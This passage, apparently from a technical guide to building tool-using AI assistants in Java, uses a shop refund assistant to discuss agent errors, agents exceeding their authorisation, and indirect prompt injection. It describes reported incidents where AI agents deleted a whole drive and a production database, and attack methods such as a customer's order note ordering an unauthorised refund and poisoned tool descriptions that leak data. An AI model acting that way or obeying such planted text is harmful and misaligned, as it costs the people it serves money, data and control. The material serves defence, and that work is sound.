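Real errors are not independent. If the model misreads the order number at the start, every later call that uses the number will also be wrong. Models also repeat failed calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with identical arguments in 30–45% of instances on two sets of questions when it planned one step at a time. When it planned the whole sequence in advance, it did so in 1.9% of instances on one set and 5.9% on the other.

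The number of tasks that go wrong depends on whether errors cluster. At 98% accuracy, a task with 20 calls contains 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only 10% of tasks would contain any, but each of those would contain four. Assuming that errors are independent would then overstate how many tasks go wrong and understate how many errors each of them contains.

Li and colleagues' results show the same effect across repeated attempts. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task and all attempts were independent, it would solve a task 20 times in a row about 0.03% of the time. It did so on 47.53% of tasks, so its successes and failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts. If the shop's assistant keeps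 misunderstanding orders with two delivery addresses, retrying won't help much, but a test with a few such orders should reveal the problem.

The model can also recover from many errors. If it looks up the wrong order, it may notice that the order contains no teapot and search again. If it corrects half of its errors, only 1% of calls stay wrong, and the chance of finishing 20 calls without an uncorrected error rises to about 82%. A wrong refund is harder to undo. If only two of the 20 calls have side effects, the chance that both are correct is about 96% under the original assumptions, provided that an uncorrected lookup error hasn't given them the wrong order.

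### Measuring actions nobody requested

A model can complete its task and still make changes that nobody wanted. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied this in programming assistants that can run commands and edit files. On harmless tasks, the agents sometimes deleted unrelated files or rewrote configuration the user hadn't mentioned. The study covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and six base models in roughly 7,500 runs, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

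Qu and colleagues prepared two versions of each scenario that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never exceeded its task when the prompt included this statement, but exceeded it in 17.1% of cases when the prompt did not. Removing the statement raised the rate of exceeding the task by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points on every base model that the products shared.

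This suggests that the shop could improve the assistant's behavior by writing in its prompt that the assistant may refund the damaged item and must leave other orders alone. But Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match the wording of such statements instead of working out the limits from the task. The shop would therefore have to anticipate each kind of overreach, and a test whose prompts spell out the limits would make the assistant look safer than it is with ordinary requests.

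*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes in 201 office tasks with 11 frontier models. They occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The shop's tests would miss such changes if they only checked that the right refund had arrived. Ambiguous requests were riskiest, but the rate still averaged 8.4% in unambiguous tasks, where the difficulty lay in how the data or tools were connected.

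These rates don't predict how often the shop's assistant would overreach, because researchers design such tasks to include an opportunity to overreach, which many real conversations lack. For example, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* tested 13 models over 25,207 runs, and every task offered both a useful but unauthorised action and a permitted way to finish. This design shows whether an agent stays within a limit when it has a choice.

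### Two deletions and the access behind them

Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* describes a real incident from December 2025 in which a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache. The assistant deleted everything on the D: drive, including photos and documents. No attacker was involved. The assistant could delete files across the whole drive, although clearing a cache only requires permission to delete files in one folder.

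In the other incident, an agent from Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes it among the incidents behind the OWASP list. The agent could do this because it had destructive access to the production system. The freeze evidently had not removed that access, so it worked only if the agent obeyed.

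Adversa AI and Cycode sell security products and recount these cases second-hand, so the details are less certain than they would be in a technical report from Google or Replit. OWASP classifies the Replit case under "Rogue Agents", a category for misalignment and concealment, rather than tool misuse. A developer can fix the permission without settling whether the agent was rogue, because a read-only account for production would have blocked the deletion either way.

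### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models make fewer mistakes. In *Beyond Function Calling*, GPT-4o scored 0.359 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 0.453. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 on repeated attempts is also large enough to matter to a shop choosing a model. If the trend continues, swapped digits and badly chosen tools should become less common.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks, with rates for individual models between 15.4% and 23.7%. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent release. More reasoning made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This suggests that giving current models longer to think won't solve the problem, though future training might help.

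Some of these violations would do little damage, so the overall rate overstates the amount of harm. But in matched scenarios, agents exceeded their authorisation at similar rates whether or not doing so directly harmed safety or privacy. An obvious risk of harm therefore did little to prevent violations.

Better models help most when the correct answer is available to them. For example, a more capable model is more likely to copy an order number correctly from the conversation or a price from the database. But authorisation may not be written down anywhere the model can read. A customer who complains about a teapot hasn't said whether the shop should cancel their next order, and a more capable model can't make that decision for them. The model can respond with a question, but it first has to identify that the customer's decision is missing.

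The software around the model may reduce overreach, although studies disagree about how much. Qu and colleagues found considerably more overreach in products that let the agent continue freely than in one that asks first. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, by contrast, the rate varied only from 18.1% to 19.7% when the surrounding software changed. The shop can't assume that switching frameworks will keep its assistant within the request.

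The shop may also use a better model more. If an upgrade halves the rate of wrong refunds and the shop then lets the assistant handle four times as many conversations, the assistant will issue twice as many wrong refunds as before.

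## Attacks through text that the model reads

Suppose the shop's staff also have an assistant, with `lookUpOrder` and `issueRefund` for any order. Customers can leave a note for the courier at checkout, and the developers have added that note to `OrderSummary` so that the assistant can answer questions about delivery. An employee asks whether order 4502 has shipped. The customer wrote in the note on that order that the shop has approved a full refund and that the assistant must issue it. `lookUpOrder` returns the note with the delivery status, and the model treats it as an instruction and calls `issueRefund` for order 4502. The customer keeps the goods and gets a refund that nobody at the shop authorised.

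This is an indirect prompt injection, a term Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use for malicious instructions in external content, such as a document, an email or a tool result, that enter the prompt through the application's own logic. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. Here the attacker never uses the assistant, and the employee who uses it may never see the note.

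The tool loop works as designed and marks the note as part of a tool result. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's message, but the model still processes both as one sequence of text. Java developers prevent a similar problem, SQL injection, with prepared statements, which send the command and the values to the database separately so that no value can change the command. A program cannot enforce an equivalent separation within a prompt.

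An injected instruction can also outlast the conversation if the shop has Spring AI's memory advisor save tool results, including the note.

### What makes an injection dangerous

A malicious note does little harm unless the model also has something worth misusing and a way to use it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls injections especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and take actions for the user. The staff assistant meets all the conditions because it reads text from strangers, has authority over every order and can send money. If `lookUpOrder` left out the note, or if the action for delivery questions had no refund tool, the same attack would fail.

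Some tools send data out in ways that can be hard to see. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) sorts the 69 tools of a common test environment by their effects. 44 only read the user's own data, and 24 write something or act on the outside world. The remaining tool, `get_webpage`, only reads, but the model chooses the web address, which can contain a customer's name and order history. If the shop gave its assistant a tool like this, a malicious note could make the assistant leak data without using any tool that a reviewer would classify as writing.

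Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it. The customer with order 4502 can't issue refunds, but the assistant can. The request passes the payment provider's check because its credentials are valid. If `issueRefund` checks that the logged-in user works for the shop, that check passes too, because the employee does work there. Neither check establishes whether she asked for this refund.

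This example is also a case of the cross-tool problem that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list. The attacker has no access to `issueRefund` but can write text that `lookUpOrder` returns, and the model follows the instruction in that text by calling `issueRefund`. Reviewing each tool separately would miss this, since `lookUpOrder` changes nothing and `issueRefund` never reads the note.

### Misleading tools from an outside server

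The attacker can also put the instruction in a tool's definition, because an application normally passes an MCP server's tool definitions to the model. The description of the carrier's `trackParcel` could direct the model to include the customer's full address and phone number in an argument called `reference`, and the model may comply. The description can also refer to the shop's own tools and influence the model even if the model never calls `trackParcel`.

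A misleading name can instead lead the model to choose the wrong tool. If a server offers a tool called `findOrder` and describes it as faster, the model may choose it over `lookUpOrder` and send order numbers to a company that has no reason to receive them.

Reviewing a tool before connecting to it gives limited protection. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes an email tool whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The model fills in a fixed template when the tool's description is harmless, but a malicious description makes it copy a password from the conversation into the email. The code and interface are identical, so a reviewer can't tell the two versions apart by inspecting them and has to rely on the description, which the attacker wrote. An MCP server can also return a different description the next time the application connects.

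Tools compiled into the application avoid this route. Java and Kotlin require annotation values to be constants, so changing the description in `@LlmTool` means changing the shop's source code or one of its libraries. `Tool.create` offers less protection because it accepts any string. If the developer builds a description from product names that sellers enter, a seller can write part of the tool's definition. The shop can also call the carrier's service from an in-process method and write that method's description itself, so the model never receives the carrier's description.

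None of this protects against the courier's note. `lookUpOrder` is compiled, reviewed and under the shop's control, but its result contains whatever the customer typed. The shop also doesn't control the tracking message that the in-process method gets from the carrier.

### From AgentDojo to adaptive attacks

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became the standard benchmark for these attacks. It has 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings (an office, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking) and 629 attack scenarios. In one task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and requests a summary. The event's calendar description contains an instruction to email an outside address.

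Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) still chose AgentDojo for their experiments in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* because its agents run tools that change a simulated environment, and code then checks whether the attacker's change took place. An agent that only claims to have sent the attacker's email therefore doesn't count as compromised.

AgentDojo's original attacks use fixed wording, and newer models resist most of them. In logs that Shavit analysed, a GPT-4o model from May 2024 followed the injected instruction in 47.7% of the attack scenarios. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. Researchers then turned to adaptive attacks, in which a person or a program revises the text based on the model's responses.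 Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences and raised the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%.

*AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive benchmark, reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without any defence. A detector called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in the banking tasks, which is more than the fixed attacks achieved with no defence.

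The user's wording also affects whether an attack succeeds. When *AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide, attacks on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of the most open tasks and 13.9% of the fully specified ones. For example, an instruction in the note to issue a refund looks more like part of the job when the user says "Sort out order 4502" than when the user asks "Has order 4502 shipped?"

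### Current models under attack

Anthropic reports results from a benchmark that it built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. The benchmark extends a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers selected because they worked against several models. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested the others through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

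The figures for GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own tests are lower. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. A low success rate for direct attacks therefore may not mean that a model is safe from attacks in the documents it reads.

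The resistance ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models depends on the test. Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's tests but the least resistant in Anthropic's, where attackers succeeded against it 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts. In the *PACE* experiments, the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Luna every time. A typical attack may succeed much less often, but real attackers can also choose the kind that works best.

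Many scenarios can also be vulnerable even when few attempts succeed. In Anthropic's adaptive tests with coding tools, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. Each scenario received 200 attempts, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced this to 4 scenarios. Success rates also vary widely by setting. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding tests, but 29.7% succeeded when it used a web browser without safeguards. The shop therefore can't assume that either rate applies to its order tools.

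Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether attacks still work on models that do well on public benchmarks. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a random, harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record blood pressure readings. Because the goal is harmless, the test measures whether a model ignores instructions in tool results separately from whether it recognises harm. Other tests combine the two. For example, a model might refuse to email a password because it recognises theft, even if it would otherwise follow instructions in a tool result.

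An automated attacker running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, had up to 320 attempts per scenario. These are the shares of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted all attempts:

| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | Full budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the shop used one of them, an attacker could refine a note by testing it on a private copy and then place a single order, so the shop would never see the failed attempts.

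These figures overstate the danger to a finished product because Google's defences outside the model were switched off, and most attackers can't test hundreds of versions against their target. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, a related attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The results are still relevant to the shop, even though the attacks had harmless goals. A refund is a routine action, so a model that looks for signs of crime may not flag it.

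*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for indirect injection, reports a higher average rate of compromise than the developers' figures. Across the tested models, a language model acting as judge classified 19.6% of attack runs as compromised, and a rule-based check classified 15.4%. The tested models include some older ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku.

Li, Wang and colleagues used the MCPTox benchmark to test attacks through poisoned tool definitions. When the models had no defenses, the benchmark's most effective group of attacks succeeded in 32.5% of cases against Qwen-3.8-27B, 56.5% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 86.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

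### Checking a call against the request

When the employee asks whether order 4502 has shipped, her question implies that the assistant needs to look up an order and has no reason to pay anyone. Several defences work out what the user authorised from the user's request, before the model reads any text from strangers, and then check each proposed tool call against that authorisation.

Shavit's audit, published in November 2026, makes one extra call to a language model at the start of a task. The model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a plan called an intent graph. The plan names the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments and any required order. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan in about six microseconds. The customer's note can't add a refund to the plan because the model writes the plan before `lookUpOrder` runs.

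Shavit tested several versions on 76 AgentDojo tasks and compared them with defences that come with the benchmark:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% completed |
| Classifier that detects injections | 7.9% | 42.1% completed |
| Language model that selects tools in advance | 6.5% | 69.7% completed |
| Audit of tools and arguments, with exempt lookups | 4.3% | 8.8% blocked |
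| Full audit, including the order of calls | 2.0% | 31.1% blocked |

Shavit considers the version in the fourth row the best compromise. It exempts tools that only read the user's own data, since an injected lookup does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. It doesn't exempt `get_webpage`. When Shavit exempted that tool from the full audit as well, successful attacks rose by 3.7 percentage points.

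The 8.8% figure understates the burden of this version. It raised an objection in 25.4% of ordinary tasks, including those it blocked, and a person or another system has to review the objections that didn't lead to a block. Shavit tried a reasoning model as the reviewer. It received the request, the plan and the earlier calls but no tool results, so text in a document could reach it only if the agent had copied that text into a call's arguments. The reviewer reduced objections to 21.1% of tasks in one set of runs. It released none of the 226 harmful calls, and each review took about 3.6 seconds.

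Selecting tools in advance is much simpler and did almost as well. The two success rates, 4.3% and 6.5%, have overlapping margins of error, and selecting tools in advance didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. Shavit doesn't claim that the audit is better.

The two figures also come from different kinds of test. AgentDojo tested its own defences with a working agent. Shavit replayed logs of the GPT-4o model from 2024 and marked the calls that the audit would have stopped. Replay can make the audit look safer than it is, because a real agent might try another route after a blocked call. It can also make the audit look more disruptive than it is, because an agent might still finish an ordinary task after a block.

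A live pilot with GPT-5.2 couldn't settle the question because the model never followed the injected text, even without a defence, although the text reached it in all 20 runs. With no successful attacks to prevent, Shavit didn't run the audit live. The published figures therefore describe protection for an older, more easily misled model against attacks that don't adapt to the audit. Shavit's email address is at Silverfort, which sells identity security products. The study's modest claims and publication of unfavourable results count in its favour, but no independent group has repeated it.

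An Embabel developer can build the simpler method with a separate model call that has no tools:

```java
enum Need { READ_ORDER, REFUND_ORDER }
record ToolPlan(List<Need> needs) {}

ToolPlan plan = context.ai().withDefaultLlm()
    .createObject("What does this request need? " + request.text(), ToolPlan.class);

List<Tool> tools = plan.needs().contains(Need.REFUND_ORDER)
    ? List.of(lookUpOrderTool, refundThisOrder)
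    : List.of(lookUpOrderTool);
```

The first model call reads only the employee's words, and the action passes `tools` to a second call that can look up the order. The method fails if the employee pastes a customer's email into the request, because the attacker's text then reaches the first call. It also doesn't help when the employee does want a refund, because the refund tool is then available and the note can still influence the amount.

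### Checking where the arguments came from

If the employee asks for a refund of 24.90 euros and the model requests 249 because of a customer's note, the model has called the right tool with the wrong argument. One way to catch this is to record where each value came from, which researchers call its provenance. The program can then accept an amount from the employee's message and reject one that appears only in a customer's note.

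*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses a gap in provenance checks. For example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source, although the user never chose that recipient. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user asked for. It applies this check to arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches, such as a recipient, a file path or a web address.

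In a test with 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded against provenance alone and 12.0% against IntentFlow. IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on the recipient and similar arguments. The 24 that succeeded altered content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file, which IntentFlow mostly doesn't restrict. An attacker could therefore still put a fraudulent link into a message to the right customer.

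On a separate set of 50 wrong values from trusted sources, checking provenance alone stopped none and IntentFlow stopped all 50. A stricter rule, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate requests because they used another name for the value. In 13 of these the value was a server address, and in three it was a person, as in "my manager". IntentFlow avoids this with hand-written directories that translate such names.

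Someone has to maintain the directories, and the system also rejects some legitimate requests. In a test with server addresses that it often couldn't identify, the system ran only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. Asking a person about the unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the person always answers correctly.

The main results also depend on information that a real system wouldn't have. The benchmark supplied the user's true intent and marked which documents contained an attack. The developers had also declared which arguments needed the strict check. When software had to infer this for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that needed the check.

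### Following influence and comparing alternatives

PACE makes two checks just before a tool runs. It builds a graph of how data moved through the conversation and looks for a path from an untrusted or secret source to the effect of the proposed call. It also lists the call's effects, such as "pays money from this account", and compares them with permissions that it derives from the user's authenticated request. Text from the model or a tool can't add to these permissions.

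Against the most effective AgentDojo attacks, PACE reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 48% to zero for Qwen-3.8-27B. It also worked when the attack was in a tool's definition, reducing the rate for Luna from 86.9% to 2.7% on MCPTox. In a small adaptive test, attackers succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With so few cases, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11.4%.

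Li, Wang and colleagues report that the agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but on a smaller set of cases from one benchmark, the share of completed tasks fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Developers also have to describe the effects of every tool in advance, and PACE blocks calls to tools without a description.

The paper's mathematical proofs cover a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can allow a call that the path check blocked if the permission check accepts it. Without this exception, the path check refused so many calls that agents completed few ordinary tasks. The path check can also fail to track a secret that the model paraphrases or splits into pieces. In the component tests, the permission check provided most of the protection.

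*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains a line that redirects the payment to account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. PROVISO is a small neural network that learns its decisions from examples. It keeps the user's instructions separate from outside text and compares the proposed payment to C with an alternative, which can be a payment to B or a refusal. A check that can only block payments would stop the attack but leave the invoice unpaid.

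With PROVISO, 0.28% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks. Yan and colleagues got this result by running both candidate courses of action in a copy of the environment before choosing one. To do the same, the shop would need a copy of its order database and a test account with the payment provider, and it would pay for two runs of every task. It would also need many past cases with labelled outcomes, because the network must be trained for each setting. Nobody has published a test with attacks designed to fool PROVISO.

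| System | What it tracks | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IntentFlow | Whether important argument values match the request and come from an allowed source | Hand-written directories, rejected requests when a name or address is unclear |
| PACE | Paths from untrusted or secret data to an effect, and permissions from the request | A description of every tool's effects, some lost tasks |
| PROVISO | Which text came from the user and which from outside, and how the proposed action compares with an alternative | Labelled examples, two trial runs in a copy of the environment |

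The success rates of the three systems can't be compared because the studies used different models and attacks. All three are research systems, and none is available as a component for Embabel, Spring AI or LangChain4j. A Java team would have to build a similar check into a wrapper around each tool or into a custom advisor.

The idea that transfers best to the shop is separating sources. The order number and the amount should come from the employee's request or the database, and a customer's note should not be able to supply either. Code inside the tool can enforce much of this without a graph or a neural network.

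### Whether training will be enough

Some evidence suggests that model training is making successful injection rare. Anthropic's 15-attempt figure fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two successive Opus models, and GPT-5.2 ignored the injected text in all 20 of Shavit's pilot runs. Kurakin and colleagues themselves note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models score below 1% on attacks from Gray Swan's competition. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Several of the external checks above also stopped legitimate work, a problem that a model trained to ignore injections can avoid. If the remaining risk becomes small compared with ordinary payment fraud, a shop could reasonably decide that an elaborate audit isn't worth its cost.

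The opposing position is that only limits outside the model give assurance, because a low measured success rate for past attacks doesn't limit how often future ones will succeed. The DeepMind results support this. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when the attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 87 when the attacker ran on Argon itself. The defending model was the same in both tests, so a model that looks safe today may become easier to attack when stronger models are released. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

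The browser result of zero is also weaker evidence for training than it appears, because it was measured with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without those safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with successes in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favor the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection with each attempt. That argument is reasonable for the staff assistant, where every attempt requires an order. But Anthropic also notes that one piece of text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so an attacker doesn't have to target the shop.

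External limits can still fail. Shavit's plan comes from a language model and can be wrong, and IntentFlow lets altered content through. The strongest guarantees come from simple restrictions. If an action has no refund tool, no note can make the model issue a refund through that action, however persuasive the note is. But this restriction covers only refunds, so the model could still repeat a false claim from the note to the employee.

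Training affects how often an attack on the staff assistant works, and the refund code affects how much each successful attack costs. If 0.2% of attempts succeeded, as in Anthropic's benchmark, an attacker who placed 500 orders with malicious notes could expect one unauthorised refund. If the code refunds only the original card, and never more than the order's price, the attacker gains at most that amount.

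## Checking arguments and permissions before acting

Customer 81 has logged in to the shop's website and reported the cracked lid from order 4417, which cost 24.90 euros. The model responds with a tool call to refund 24.90 euros for order 4471. It has swapped two digits, and order 4471 belongs to someone else.

The input schema accepts such a call. The application needs three checks, and each one uses more information than the last:

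| Check | Questions for a refund | Who performs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Is the amount a number? Is it above zero? | The framework checks types and lists of allowed values. The method checks ranges and missing values. |
| Meaning | Does the order exist? Is that much money left to refund? | The method |
| Authority | May this user refund this order? | The method, using an identity from the application |

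The frameworks do most of the argument checking when they convert the model's JSON into Java or Kotlin values, but they miss some errors. LangChain4j 1.x, for example, treats a missing `int` or `boolean` as an error but passes a missing object to the method as null, even if the schema marks it as required. `BigDecimal` is an object type, so a refund tool that takes its amount as a `BigDecimal` can receive null instead.

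The framework can't do the other two checks for the developer because it has no information about what the customer paid or which orders are theirs.

### An unsafe refund tool

This method performs none of the three checks itself:

```java
@LlmTool(description = "Refund an order.")
public String refund(String orderId, BigDecimal amount, String customerId) {
    payments.refund(orderId, amount, customerId);
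    return "Refund processed.";
}
```

`payments.refund` records the refund against the order and sends the money to the card stored for the customer specified by `customerId`. The model supplies that argument, so it chooses who receives the money. Like an access level that the model picks for itself, `customerId` is only a request and doesn't prove who is logged in.

The customer number a model passes to a tool may not be real. Customers rarely type their customer number into a chat, and Spring AI's guide warns that models make up required values they can't determine.

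### The corrected version

The corrected method takes the customer's identity from the tool call context, which the application fills in and the model never receives. The context also holds a claim number, which the shop creates when a customer first reports damage and keeps if the customer reloads the page or writes again about the same damage.

```java
@LlmTool(description = "Refund all or part of one of this customer's orders.")
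public String refund(
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Order number, four digits") String orderId,
        @LlmTool.Param(description = "Amount in euros") BigDecimal amount,
        ToolCallContext context) {

    String customerId = context.get("customerId");
    String claimId = context.get("claimId");
    if (customerId == null || claimId == null) {
        return "No refund made: this conversation has no open claim.";
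    }
    if (orderId == null || !orderId.matches("[0-9]{4}")) {
        return "No refund made: an order number has four digits.";
    }
    if (amount == null || amount.signum() <= 0 || amount.scale() > 2) {
        return "No refund made: give an amount above zero, in euros and cents.";
    }

    Refund refund;
    try {
        refund = ledger.reserve(claimId, customerId, orderId, amount);
    } catch (RefundRefused e) {
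        return "No refund made: " + e.getMessage();
    }

    if (refund.status() == PENDING) {
        // The claim number is the idempotency key.
        refund = ledger.record(refund,
            payments.refund(refund.orderId(), refund.amount(), refund.claimId()));
    }
    return switch (refund.status()) {
        case PAID -> "Refunded " + refund.amount() + " euros for order "
            + refund.orderId() + ".";
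        case DECLINED -> "No refund made: the payment provider declined it.";
        case PENDING -> "Refund status unknown. A member of staff will check.";
    };
}
```

The method checks the form itself and leaves meaning and authority to `reserve`, which belongs to a separate Spring component:

```java
@Transactional
public Refund reserve(String claimId, String customerId,
                      String orderId, BigDecimal amount) {
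    Order order = orders.lockForCustomer(orderId, customerId);
    if (order == null) {
        throw new RefundRefused("this customer has no order " + orderId + ".");
    }
    Refund earlier = refunds.findByClaim(claimId);
    if (earlier != null) {
        return earlier;
    }
    BigDecimal left = order.paid().subtract(refunds.totalFor(orderId));
    if (amount.compareTo(left) > 0) {
        throw new RefundRefused("at most " + left + " euros can still be refunded.");
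    }
    return refunds.save(new Refund(claimId, orderId, amount));   // starts as PENDING
}
```

`lockForCustomer` searches only the logged-in customer's orders, so the permission check is part of the query and a later edit can't easily drop it. An order that doesn't exist and an order that belongs to someone else produce the same message, so nobody can use the tool to find out which order numbers are real. The method also locks the order's row in the database, because otherwise two parallel calls could each find 24.90 euros left and both go ahead.

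`totalFor` adds up the paid and pending refunds for the order. `reserve` needs its own component because Spring starts a transaction only when the call comes from outside the object.

### Three bad calls

Order 4417 cost 24.90 euros, and the shop has refunded none of it yet. These are the results of three bad calls while customer 81 is logged in:

| Tool call | Unsafe version | Corrected version |
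| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 4417, amount -24.90 | Sends a negative refund to the payment provider, which may reject it or charge the customer | "No refund made: give an amount above zero, in euros and cents." |
| Order 4417, amount 249.00 | Pays 249 euros if the provider allows it | "No refund made: at most 24.90 euros can still be refunded." |
| Order 4471, amount 24.90 | Pays customer 81 for someone else's order | "No refund made: this customer has no order 4471." |

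The message in each corrected version includes what the model needs to change. After the third message, the model can reread the conversation, find order 4417 and try again.

Some wrong calls pass all three checks. For example, the model might issue an otherwise valid refund when the customer only asked about the returns policy. The shop would need a person to approve the refund to prevent this.

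The staff assistant also needs a different authority check. Employees may refund any order, so a search limited to one customer's orders doesn't apply. The application can instead leave `orderId` out of the schema and use the context to supply the number of the order shown on the employee's screen. A note in another order could then no longer redirect the refund.

### Paying once when the call repeats

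The corrected tool sends an idempotency key with each payment request. If the provider receives the same key again, it returns the outcome of the first request instead of paying again. If a timeout leaves the refund pending and the model repeats the call, `reserve` finds the pending refund and the tool sends the same key, so the customer gets the money only once.

The key determines which calls count as repeats. A new random key for every call would give no protection, since no two calls would match. A key chosen by the model has the same weakness, because the model can write a different one each time. If the key included the amount, a model that tried 20 euros and then 24 would issue two refunds, provided the order's balance covered both. Using the claim number as the key limits each claim to one refund.

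One drawback is that a customer who reports a cracked lid and later finds a broken spout needs a second claim, which the application has to create.

On a repeat, the tool resends the stored amount even if the model passes a different one, because a provider may reject a reused key if the request details have changed. Providers also keep keys for a limited time, so the shop should settle pending refunds before their keys expire. A unique constraint on the claim number in the refunds table also stops two parallel calls from using the same claim for different orders.

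Spring AI 2.0 also has a cruder limit, which by default allows 40 calls to any one tool and 150 in total per turn. A developer can lower the limit for a single tool, but a limit of one, like `OneShotPerLoopTool`, would prevent a second refund only until the customer's next message.

LangChain4j has an experimental feature that undoes completed calls when a later tool fails. In its example, the model credits one bank account, the withdrawal from the other fails, and the library runs a method marked `@CompensateFor("credit")` to take the money back. This works for entries in the shop's own database but poorly for card refunds, because undoing a refund means charging the customer again. If the compensating method fails, LangChain4j only logs the failure.

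### Which errors reach the model

The corrected tool's code defines every message it returns, except those from unexpected exceptions such as a lost database connection. By default, Spring AI 2.0 sends the message of any `RuntimeException` to the model and throws checked exceptions to the calling code. A setting makes it throw both kinds to the calling code, but then the model can't recover from any error that a tool reports as an exception.

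In LangChain4j, an exception class can implement `ToolErrorVisibleToLlm` to supply a separate message for the model, such as "No order has this ID. The user should check the number." With the handler `failInvocationUnlessVisibleToLlm()`, every other exception stops the interaction. LangChain4j's developers plan to make this handler the default.

### Setting the tool call context

In Embabel 1.5.5-SNAPSHOT, a tool method receives the context by declaring a `ToolCallContext` parameter. Embabel leaves that parameter out of the input schema and fills it in when the tool runs. The application sets the values before the agent starts:

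```java
var options = new ProcessOptions().withToolCallContext(Map.of(
    "customerId", session.customerId(),
    "claimId", claim.id()));
```

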